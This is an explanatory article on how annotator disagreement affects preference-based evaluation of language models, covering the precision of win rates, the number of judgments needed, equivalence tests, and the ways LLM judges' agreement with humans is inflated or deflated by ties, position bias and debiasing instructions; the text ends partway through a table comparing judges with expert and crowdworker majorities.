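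The evidence against a general advantage comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). They had 33 students both score and compare the same chatbot responses, with two students per item. They asked only about "quality" so that the students could interpret the word themselves.

| | Ratings turned into preferences | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
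| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Tie disagreement | 32% | 22% |
| Strong disagreement | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct comparison led to fewer disagreements over ties but more opposite choices, so the weighted kappas are nearly equal. The students gave the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two students agreed when using the same format.

Only about a quarter of the items with the largest disagreements were the same in both formats. If annotators' stable preferences about length or style caused most disagreements, they should usually disagree on the same items in either format. The low overlap is only modest evidence against that explanation, because with two annotators per item, random error would reduce the overlap even if the explanation were correct.

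Comparison seems to help most when annotators use a rating scale differently, but it can't help much when they want different things from a text.

### Narrower questions and training

Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement even when annotators still give ratings instead of comparisons. Zouhar and colleagues rewrote the guidelines for scoring translations, added an interactive tutorial and described what each range of scores meant. For example, a score of 65% to 80% meant a mostly natural translation with minor inaccuracies. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while the difference between two scores by the same translator barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.5. This suggests that the new instructions mainly made the translators' standards more similar and did little to make each translator more careful.

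Even small changes in the wording of guidelines can affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend practice rounds with feedback, short tasks and a small pilot study. If annotators disagree in the pilot, researchers can ask whether the instructions were ambiguous or the task depends on personal judgment.

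For the lentil answers, an evaluator could replace "Which is more informative?" with narrower questions. "Which answer would teach a beginner more?" favours Y, while "Which answer lets the user start cooking sooner?" favours X. Ana and Ben might well agree on both. Asking separately about grammatical errors would keep the rule-like part of fluency apart from style.

### Can guidelines remove the preferences they should measure?

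Researchers can also raise agreement by telling annotators in the guidelines what to prefer. If researchers told Ana and Ben to choose the shorter of two correct answers, both would choose X, but their votes would not show which answer readers want.

Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers aimed for high agreement and achieved it with a detailed coding scheme. But the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would agree with.

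Some annotation tasks have a single correct answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, while others depend on people's experiences and beliefs. Disagreement on the first kind of task is error, and an evaluator should try to remove it. On the second kind, some of the disagreement is information the evaluator wants. Spelling and most grammar are closer to the first kind, while style and informativeness are closer to the second.

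A rule can therefore remove either noise or preferences, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. The rule that simple English is as good as complex English makes sense when testing whether a model writes correctly, but when testing which text people would rather read, it removes some of the preferences the test is meant to measure.

One way to reduce this risk is to specify the reader and leave the judgment to the annotators. If Ana and Ben read "The user is new to cooking and is deciding what to buy", they know whose needs to consider but still have to decide which answer meets them. The result applies only to that kind of reader, so an evaluator who also cares about experienced cooks has to ask about them separately.

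An evaluator can also check the guidelines by asking ordinary readers which of the same outputs they prefer, without giving them detailed instructions. If the trained annotators agree with each other more than the readers do, and still favour the same system as the readers by a similar margin, the guidelines probably removed mostly noise. If the trained annotators favour a different system, the guidelines have probably changed what the evaluation measures.

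## What can a win rate show when annotators disagree?

A win rate is an average over prompts and people, and very different sets of judgments can have the same average. A win rate of 50%, for example, doesn't necessarily mean the two systems are equally good.

### Four ways to reach 50%

Suppose a tie counts as half a win for each system. X's win rate is then 50% in all of these cases:

| Cause | Tie rate | Two annotators name opposite winners | Same answer when asked again | X's win rate for one annotator |
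|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ties: everyone answers "tie" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guessing: everyone tosses a coin | 0% | 50% | 50% | About 50% |
| Opposite tastes: half the pool always prefers X, half always Y | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% or 0% |
| Split prompts: everyone prefers X on the same half of the prompts | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When each item has one judgment and no record of who made it, a researcher can identify only the case where every annotator calls every item a tie. Adding a second annotator to each item also identifies the case where everyone prefers one model on some prompts and the other model on the rest, because the two annotators always agree. If annotators are guessing, or if half of them prefer one model and half prefer the other, the two annotators pick opposite winners half the time. To distinguish these last two cases, a researcher needs to know who made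 each judgment or ask some annotators to judge the same items again.

An annotator's own win rate may not be enough to distinguish consistent preferences from guessing. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and model X writes the shorter answer on half the prompts. Every annotator then splits their votes evenly between X and Y, as a guesser would on average. Unlike guessers, they would repeat their answers if asked again, and any two of them would agree on every item or on none.

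Real evaluations mix these causes. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK chatted with two unnamed models at once and compared them. They called a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because these issues never came up in many conversations. With 65% ties, a system that won every decisive comparison would have a half-credit win rate of only 67.5%.

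The same study found that, among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Age groups may have different tastes, but participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked about different things, some of the gap between age groups comes from their different prompts. Separating the effect of taste from the effect of topic would require people of different ages to judge the same conversations.

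The same problem arises with language groups. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped LMArena votes by prompt language. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups favoured opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. Part of this disagreement may be chance, because these are the most extreme pairs and some groups may have few votes on a given pair.

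A single ranking hides real differences in what groups want. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that the Bradley–Terry model treats all votes as coming from one average person, and gives an example in which 40% of people dislike every model at the top. Khalaf and colleagues instead look for a mix of models that does as well as possible in the worst-served group. On LMArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average, but the mix also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The mix raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. A simpler remedy is to report each group's win rate next to the average.

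### How precise is a win rate?

As before, a choice of X scores +1, a tie 0 and a choice of Y −1. An annotator's score for an item is the average score the whole pool would give that item plus the annotator's departure from that average. The pool's averages differ between items because X does better on some prompts than on others. The variance of these averages is the item variance, $I$, and the variance of the departures is the within-item variance, $V$.

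Using $k$ annotators per item divides $V$ by $k$, and averaging over $n$ independently chosen items then divides everything by $n$:

$$\text{variance of the mean score} = \frac{I + V/k}{n}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for tests in which a language model answers each question several times.

In Matrix A, the scores have a total variance of about 0.745. The within-item variance is 0.345, which leaves an item variance of about 0.40. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is the square root of the variance of the mean score:

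- 200 items with one annotator each: √(0.745/200) = 0.061
- 200 items with two annotators each: √((0.40 + 0.345/2)/200) = 0.054
- 400 items with one annotator each: √(0.745/400) = 0.043

A change of 0.10 in the mean score moves the half-credit win rate by 5 percentage points, so we multiply a standard error by 50 to convert it to win-rate points.

| | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.40 | 0.21 |
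| Within-item variance | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Standard error, 200 items, one annotator | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error, 200 items, two annotators | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard error, 200 items, unlimited annotators | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, 400 items, one annotator | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |

X's win rate across all votes in Matrix A is 55.3%. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 50.0% to 60.5%, so the evidence that X is ahead is borderline.

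With two annotators, Matrix B has a slightly smaller standard error than Matrix A, although it contains almost three times as many strong disagreements. This is because the standard error includes variation from sampling new prompts as well as new annotators. In Matrix A, much of the variation comes from X being better on some prompts and Y on others, and adding annotators doesn't reduce that variation.

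If the 200 prompts are the only ones that matter, the item variance drops out of the formula. The standard error is then 1.5 points for Matrix A and 2.0 for Matrix B, so Matrix A is better evidence about these prompts. The two matrices are about equally good evidence about new prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction with the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions count.

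### When is a second judgment worth buying?

For a fixed number of judgments, judging new items gives a more precise win rate than judging the same items twice. The variance of a win rate from 400 judgments is $(I+V)/400$ if one annotator judges each of 400 items, and $(2I+V)/400$ if two annotators judge each of 200 items. In Matrix A, even unlimited annotators on the same 200 items would give a win rate no more precise than one annotator on each of 400.

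But items also cost money. Someone has to write the prompts, which in the study by Sencar and colleagues meant three senior scholars. If preparing an item costs $c$ times as much as one judgment, the most efficient number of annotators per item is roughly

$$k = \sqrt{c \times V/I}$$

For Matrix A, this gives one annotator per item if an item costs as much as a judgment, and two if it costs five times as much. For Matrix B, where annotators disagree more about each item, it gives two and four.

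An evaluator who also wants to measure agreement can compromise by sending only some items to a second annotator. For example, 400 judgments could cover 300 items, with a random 100 judged twice. With the variances from Matrix A, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, close to the 2.2 points for 400 items judged once each.

Each system usually writes one answer per prompt, and another attempt might have been better or worse. This randomness is part of the item variance, so new outputs or new prompts can reduce it, but more annotators can't. Wang found that in tests with automatic scoring, such randomness usually exceeds the variation between questions, which makes repeated sampling worthwhile in those tests.

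*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about annotators. It reports that, on a fixed budget, fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can give more reproducible results. The conclusions probably differ because the metrics differ. Some metrics compare the whole spread of human answers on each item with a model's answers, and one answer per item gives little information about that spread. A win rate only averages votes, so it doesn't need many votes on the same item.

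Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. In their simulations with toxicity ratings of social media comments, accuracy worked best with one rating per comment, while a measure of the distance between two distributions of answers worked best with ten.

### How many judgments does a small lead need?

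*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a simple rule for decisive judgments. If $\delta$ is the preference margin, written as a fraction, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% significance level, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the lead if it is real. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed.

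| True win rate, ties dropped | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

If annotators call ties on 24% of items, as Ana does, getting 731 decisive judgments takes about 960 in total.

Many comparisons are easier than this. Among the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. According to the paper, the margin is this wide partly because of selection, since pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Six of the 34 pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and detecting the median margin among those six takes 506 judgments. Close pairs were more common on BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them. Margins there were 10 points or less in 27 of 66 pairs.

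The paper recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, but such a pilot is too small for planning. In its example, the pilot win rate is 56% from 50 judgments. The 95% interval for that rate is about 42% to 70%, so the required number of judgments could be as low as 67 or impossibly large. It is safer to decide what size of lead would matter and plan for that.

The rule also assumes that judgments are independent. The paper tests this by grouping votes on the same prompt and finds almost no effect. But over 99.9% of prompts occurred only once for a given pair of models, so almost every group held a single vote and the test could detect little. The paper does not group votes by visitor, although one visitor's votes are likely to reflect that person's tastes.

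If each visitor casts $m$ votes and any two votes from the same visitor have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 votes per visitor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the number needed rises from 731 to about 1,430.

Related prompts have a similar effect. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. A preference evaluation with ten prompts about each document needs the same correction.

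### Why a null result is not evidence of equality

Ana's answers alone in Matrix A give X a win rate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 61%. The interval includes 50%, so X's lead is not statistically significant. But it also includes 60%, so reporting that the systems are equally good would be wrong. A small enough study will find no significant difference between any two systems.

To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would treat as unimportant. They then check, as in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), whether the whole 95% interval lies within that range. If the allowed difference is 5 points, the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%, and Ana's interval does not.

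*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking a 90% interval, which is slightly less strict.

If two systems are equal, an evaluator needs about 1,100 independent decisive judgments for a 90% chance of showing that the win rate is within 5 points of 50%. Showing that it is within 2 points takes about 6,800.

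Even a successful test shows only that the average is close to 50%, so systems that divide annotators into two opposing groups could easily pass it.

### Experts and crowdworkers: different votes, same ranking

A win rate also depends on the annotator pool. Jha's experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref items where each pool's two annotators agreed with each other. Yet both pools ranked the six models in the same order. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts also produced identical rankings.

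Annotators can disagree on individual items and still produce a stable ranking, because opposite choices cancel out in the total. A stable ranking therefore doesn't mean the verdicts on individual items are reliable, which matters to anyone who uses those verdicts to train a model or check an LLM judge.

The unanimous items are 28% of the dataset, and Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because these items are probably easier than the rest. But some opposite verdicts would occur even if the two pools had the same tastes. Suppose that on every item, 82% of people prefer the same output. If we draw two pairs of people at random and both pairs are unanimous, the pairs will name opposite winners about 9% of the time.

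The 9.2% rate alone doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers differ. Researchers can test this with the same data by forming two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting how often unanimous mixed pairs choose opposite winners. If that rate is also about 9%, the type of annotator made little difference on these items.

The win rates are better evidence. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. For these rankings, Jha settled splits with a fixed rule. The two pools then named opposite winners on 30% of comparisons, and only one pool called a tie on another 15%. If those differences were random, they would typically move a win rate by about 1 point, assuming each model took part in a similar number of comparisons. The observed shifts are nearly twice as large, so the pools probably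 favour slightly different models.

Whether such shifts change a ranking depends on the gaps between models. From first to last, the gaps in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places. He then spreads different numbers of models evenly over the same range:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
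|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

Jha trusts this extrapolation because resampling the real items also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. That match is weak support, since the real models are not evenly spaced, and the same calculation with their actual gaps gives about a 60% chance of a changed ranking. Resampling items also keeps the same annotators, while the calculation assumes a new shift between pools each time, so the two methods don't estimate quite the same thing.

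The general point still holds, because fitting more models into the same range makes the gaps between them smaller. But 0.86 is a rough figure, and it includes swaps between nearly equal models, which may not matter to a reader who treats close neighbours as tied. For a reader who cares about the exact order, even the six-model figure of 0.28 is too high to justify Jha's view that such a leaderboard is safe to report.

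### Annotators are a sample too

Like the interval for kappa, most significance tests treat the items as a sample but the annotators as fixed. Sadab and Sakhawat show how much this can matter in their emoji study, where three Bangla speakers rated eight models.

They tested whether the models' average ratings differed by more than chance. The test statistic, F, divides the variation between the models by a measure of noise, so a value near 1 means no sign of a real difference. The result depends on what counts as noise:

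| Noise term | F | p-value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual error, the variation left after allowing for models, raters and sentences | 18.62 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ | Would these three raters still rate the models differently on new sentences? |
| System-by-rater interaction, the raters' disagreement about which models are better | 0.59 | 0.76 | Would other raters also find these differences? |

Sadab and Sakhawat compared the models two at a time. In the usual test over sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly, but none did when they treated each rater as one observation. The difference was in the same direction for all three raters in only 5 pairs.

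The winner also depended on which raters were on the panel. With all three, Gemma 3 27B came first. Removing one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and removing a different rater put it last. Different preferences for length may explain some of this. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer summaries.

If the claim is about Bangla speakers in general, the interaction is the right noise term. But with only three raters, that test has little power, so its result doesn't show that the models are equally good. The raters also used a five-point scale, and they might have disagreed less if they had compared outputs directly.

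Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that their 290 sentences would need 27 raters for a reliable ranking, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. The second conclusion is sound, because more sentences don't reduce the raters' disagreement about the models. But 27 raters is probably too low, because they treat the observed spread between the models' averages as real. Three raters who disagree this much would produce a spread at least as large even if the models were equally good.

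The same problem affects pairwise evaluations. The variance formula above treats annotators' departures from the pool average as independent, but an annotator who leans towards X does so on many items. Suppose individual annotators' win rates for X have a standard deviation of 8 points across the pool. With three annotators, the standard error can't fall below 8/√3, or 4.6 points, however many items they judge. With 30 annotators, the minimum is 1.5 points.

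A simple way to allow for this is to calculate a separate win rate for each annotator. Suppose five annotators each make forced choices on a different set of 200 items, and X wins 62%, 58%, 55%, 51% and 44% of their votes. The average is 54%. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a 95% interval from 51% to 57%, so X seems to be ahead. Treating the five win rates as the data gives an interval from about 45% to 63%. The wider interval is more appropriate because the annotators' win rates vary about twice as much as chance alone would explain.

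Pandita and colleagues used safety and toxicity ratings to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human raters and a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered. In one test with 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for every conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, and accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on some metrics.

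In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, it took about 100 to 200 raters for the ranking of speech systems to reach a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from all raters. A typical expert panel has three or five. The 0.95 standard is somewhat lenient because the full ranking includes the smaller group's votes. The order also became stable before the scores were precise, so small gaps between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

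## What does it mean for a language model judge to agree with humans?

Researchers who validate an LLM judge usually report how often its choices match human ones. On the first turn of MT-Bench in 2023, GPT-4 matched a human voter in 85% of comparisons, while two human voters matched in 81%. Both figures exclude ties. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A judge can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority, so the four-point lead doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a typical person.

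### The highest possible agreement with one person

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular of two outputs. Two people drawn at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person with probability $p$, which is at least as high. If 80% of people prefer one output, two random people agree 68% of the time, while the judge agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

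How high this judge would score on MT-Bench depends on how the disagreement is spread over the items. These are the two extremes:

| Spread of disagreement | Two people agree | Majority-answer judge agrees with one person |
|---|---|---|
| The same on every item, with about 89% preferring one output | 81% | 89% |
| 62% of items unanimous, 38% split evenly | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, $p$ solves $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.81$, which gives

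$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\times0.81-1}}{2}\approx0.894$$

In the second row, no judge can do better than 50% on the evenly split items, so always siding with the majority brings no advantage.

GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, while human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. If human disagreement were spread evenly across items, GPT-4 would have given the majority's answer on about 94% of items, compared with 89% for a typical voter. If disagreement were concentrated on a few items, GPT-4 could not have reached 85% on the same items that produced the 81%.

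But the two figures don't cover the same items. GPT-4's figure leaves out comparisons where its verdict was a tie or changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. If human voters called ties at the rate in the reconstructed matrix (21%), they picked a winner in about 1,056 of the 1,343 comparisons with GPT-4. GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders in 859 of those. The other 19% were probably harder than average. If a coin toss settled them, GPT-4 would agree with people 78% of the time. Treating human pairs the same way gives 76%, so GPT-4's lead shrinks to two points.

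With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a voter 66% of the time on each turn, while two voters agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. The 95% interval for the four-point lead is about 0 to 8 points, even if we treat all the votes as independent.

The 85% figure means that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as another graduate student would have, on answers from six models of very different strength. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 was better than a person or that its choices were correct. The figure also depends on which models were compared, because agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

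Zheng and colleagues report their own upper bound, the rate at which a single voter agreed with the human majority, which was 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second. This bound is too high because each voter's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people vote X, X and Y, two of the three agree with the majority, although only one of the three pairs agrees. A judge from outside the panel doesn't get this advantage because it has no vote in the majority. With two or three voters per item, the result is always halfway between pairwise agreement and 100%, which is 90.5% for the first turn and 91% for the second. The published counts suggest an average of about 2.4 voters on these items, so we can infer almost nothing from the 90% about how disagreement was spread.

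When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its reasoning. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had probably missed something, but a fluent argument for the other answer might have persuaded people whether or not it was right. The study had no control group that read arguments against GPT-4's choice.

### Agreement with a majority and with an individual

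The difference between matching a majority and matching one person is largest when people disagree a lot. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people compare pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and choose the more persuasive one, with no tie option. About 58 people judged each of the 50 pairs, and GPT-5-mini judged the same pairs.

| Comparison | Agreement |
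|---|---|
| Two people | 56% |
| One person and the majority | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini and the majority | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini and one person (estimated) | 57–58% |

The judge agrees with the human majority on 72% of pairs, and a typical person does so on 65%. Bamberger and colleagues instead compare the 72% with the 56% agreement between two individuals. This gives a larger gap of 16 points, because people also agree with the majority more often than with another individual. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around the judge's 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, which includes 65%.

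The last row is an estimate because the study does not report how often GPT-5-mini agreed with individuals. If every majority had the average size of 65.2%, GPT-5-mini would match one person 0.72 × 65.2% + 0.28 × 34.8% = 57% of the time. The true figure is probably slightly higher, since GPT-5-mini did better on pairs with larger majorities. Either way, GPT-5-mini agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

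This study also shows that the ceiling can be measured when enough people judge each item. From the 56% agreement rate alone, we could only say that a judge that always gives the majority answer would agree with individuals between 56% and 67% of the time. The measured value, 65%, is near the top of that range, so disagreement was spread over most of the pairs.

The study also found that GPT-5-mini agreed with the remaining voters at least as well as a person did 84% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 72%, because the judge also gets credit whenever it and the person give the same answer. A coin toss would score about 67% by this measure, and a typical person about 77%.

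### Why 85% agreement can come with a kappa of 0.5

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges' "exact match" with the human votes from MT-Bench ranged from 79% to 85%, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa's correction for chance.

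That correction cannot produce such a large gap by itself. Exact match excludes every item that the human called a tie. If only two answers remain and they are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70.

The kappa values almost certainly include the human ties. The paper describes MT-Bench as having three labels (A, B and tie) and chance agreement of about one third, so a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of 65%. That is close to GPT-4's 66% agreement in 2023 with ties included. Exact match and kappa are therefore computed on different sets of items.

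| Assumption | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common answers | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Three equally common answers | 85% | 33% | 0.78 |
| People call ties on 21% of items, the judge never does | 67% | 39.5% | 0.46 |

The judge in the last row picks the same winner as the person on 85% of the items where the person chose one, and misses every human tie. This alone lowers kappa to about the level the paper reports. For a judge with 85% exact match, the chance correction accounts for about 15 points of the gap, and ties account for most of the other 20 or so.

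RewardBench, another of the paper's three benchmarks, has no human ties and puts the better answer in a random position. The correction works as expected there. Judges with 94% exact match had a kappa of about 0.88, a gap of only 6 points.

Norman and colleagues also incorrectly state that balanced labels raise chance agreement. Chance agreement rises when one answer dominates, as in the kappa paradox. With two possible answers, it is 50% if both annotators choose each answer equally often, but 82% if both choose the same answer 90% of the time.

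If votes for A and B were equally common, the reconstructed MT-Bench matrices imply a kappa between two human voters of about 0.43 on the first turn and 0.49 on the second, so a kappa near 0.5 is not a sign of a poor judge here either. The 21 judges fall on both sides of these values. Because people disagree with each other this much, a better judge has little room to stand out.

The third benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and the judges differed far more on it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.49 and 0.47), but on JudgeBench they scored 0.88 and 0.28. Two judges can therefore match people's preferences about equally well even though one is much worse at recognising a correct answer.

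### Ties from swapping the order

Zheng and colleagues dealt with position bias by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie unless GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, so its bias can't give either system extra wins.

When conflicting verdicts from the two orders count as a tie, the number of ties depends partly on the strength of the judge's position bias. Suppose a judge perceives X as better than Y by $d$ points, and being shown first adds $b$ points to a response's score. With X first, the judge chooses X if $d$ is above $-b$. With X second, it chooses X only if $d$ is above $b$. The verdicts conflict whenever the difference is smaller than the bias, so a more biased judge needs a larger difference to name a winner.

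The 2023 results fit this account. GPT-4 chose consistently in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in quality. An inconsistent verdict is therefore some evidence that the two answers are close in quality.

GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject. In a test with two GPT-3.5 answers to each question, it was consistent on 86% of mathematics comparisons but only 36% of those in the humanities. Even in mathematics, it was often inaccurate. In a separate test on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials.

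Excluding these ties can make very different judges look alike. Each judge in the next table compared answers for about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Agreement without ties | Comparisons counted | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 1,944 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 1,567 | 54% |
| Claude | 84% | 1,475 | 53% |

The judges' rates of agreement with humans differ by at most four points when ties are excluded, but GPT-4 leads by at least ten points when ties are included. The other two judges gave fewer consistent verdicts, so the first column leaves out more of the comparisons that were difficult for them.

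Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. Jha found that three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the average reversal rate was about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this position bias. The most repeatable judge Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest score of 0.99 but also the largest position bias, choosing one side about 69% of the time.

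### Ties from a score threshold

When a judge scores each answer separately, coarse scores produce many ties, as they did for GPT-5, while scores with many decimal places almost never tie.

Machine translation researchers encountered the problem of ties before LLM judges were widespread. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared automatic scores with those of expert translators. For English-to-German, the experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs. Metric-X, which gives decimal scores, tied 0.7% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge tied 70%.

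Their solution, called tie calibration, treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. It tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, where a pair counts as correct if the judge names the same winner as the experts or both call a tie. A fair test needs separate data for choosing the threshold, because the best threshold on one set of items may be fitted to that set's tie rate. Accuracy also needs a baseline, since calling every English-to-German pair a tie would be right 53% of the time.

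Deutsch and colleagues also measured ties by precision and recall:

- **Tie precision** is the share of the judge's ties that people also called ties.
- **Tie recall** is the share of people's ties that the judge also called ties.

If we treat Ben as the judge and Ana as the human reference in Matrix A, Ben's tie precision is 20/50 = 40% and his tie recall is 20/48 = 42%. The cautious version of Ben has a recall of 71%, but his precision drops to 27%, barely above the 24% he would get by calling ties at random. Raising a score threshold usually involves the same trade-off.

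On the first turn of MT-Bench, the same reconstruction gives GPT-4 a tie precision of about 44% and a recall of about 54%. People called ties on only 21% of items, so a human tie was more likely than average when GPT-4 called one, even though GPT-4's ties included its inconsistent verdicts. In more than half of GPT-4's ties, however, the human voter had named a winner.

Leaving ties out of an evaluation can also reward a judge for avoiding hard items. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands. In some groups of translations, every score became the same, which made the standard correlation undefined. The calculation skipped those groups, and the average correlation rose sharply even though the scores contained less information.

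### Instructions that turn real differences into ties

Researchers can also create false ties by telling a judge what to ignore. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied LLM judges' tendency to favour answers that display sources. On one set of questions, when two answers had the same content but only one had citation-like formatting, GPT-5.5 preferred the formatted one 86% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore the formatting correctly turned all of these preferences into ties.

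The researchers then tried the instructions on 100 pairs with a real difference. In each pair, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain one gave the full chain of evidence and the one with citations left out a step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs.

Under one version of the instructions, judges had to put correctness first, use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, and ignore formatting. These instructions described the right distinction, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties on 42% of the pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%, compared with 9% for people. Their tie precision was 12% and 15%, meaning that people had also called a tie on only about five of the pairs each judge tied. Random ties would have a precision of about 9%.

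Under the strictest version, the rate at which GPT-5.5 chose the better answer fell to 2%. That result is less informative because the judges were following instructions to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct, even if one had better support.

A test with only obvious errors would not have revealed the damage, because the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong. Zhao and colleagues also included pairs with differences so small that people mostly called them ties, and the judges' ties were appropriate for those pairs. A test of new instructions therefore needs pairs with a small but real difference, as well as equal pairs and obvious errors.

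The researchers recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task into two steps. The judge first rewrote both answers as plain lists of claims, supporting facts and missing steps, and then compared the lists. The commercial judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases. This method costs more than five times as much as a single comparison. Much of the judging may also happen in the first step, since it already lists what is missing.

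### Which humans does the judge agree with?

An agreement rate also depends on the annotator pool. Jha compared three LLM judges with the expert and crowdworker majorities in MultiPref, using only items on which the judge was consistent in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
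| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
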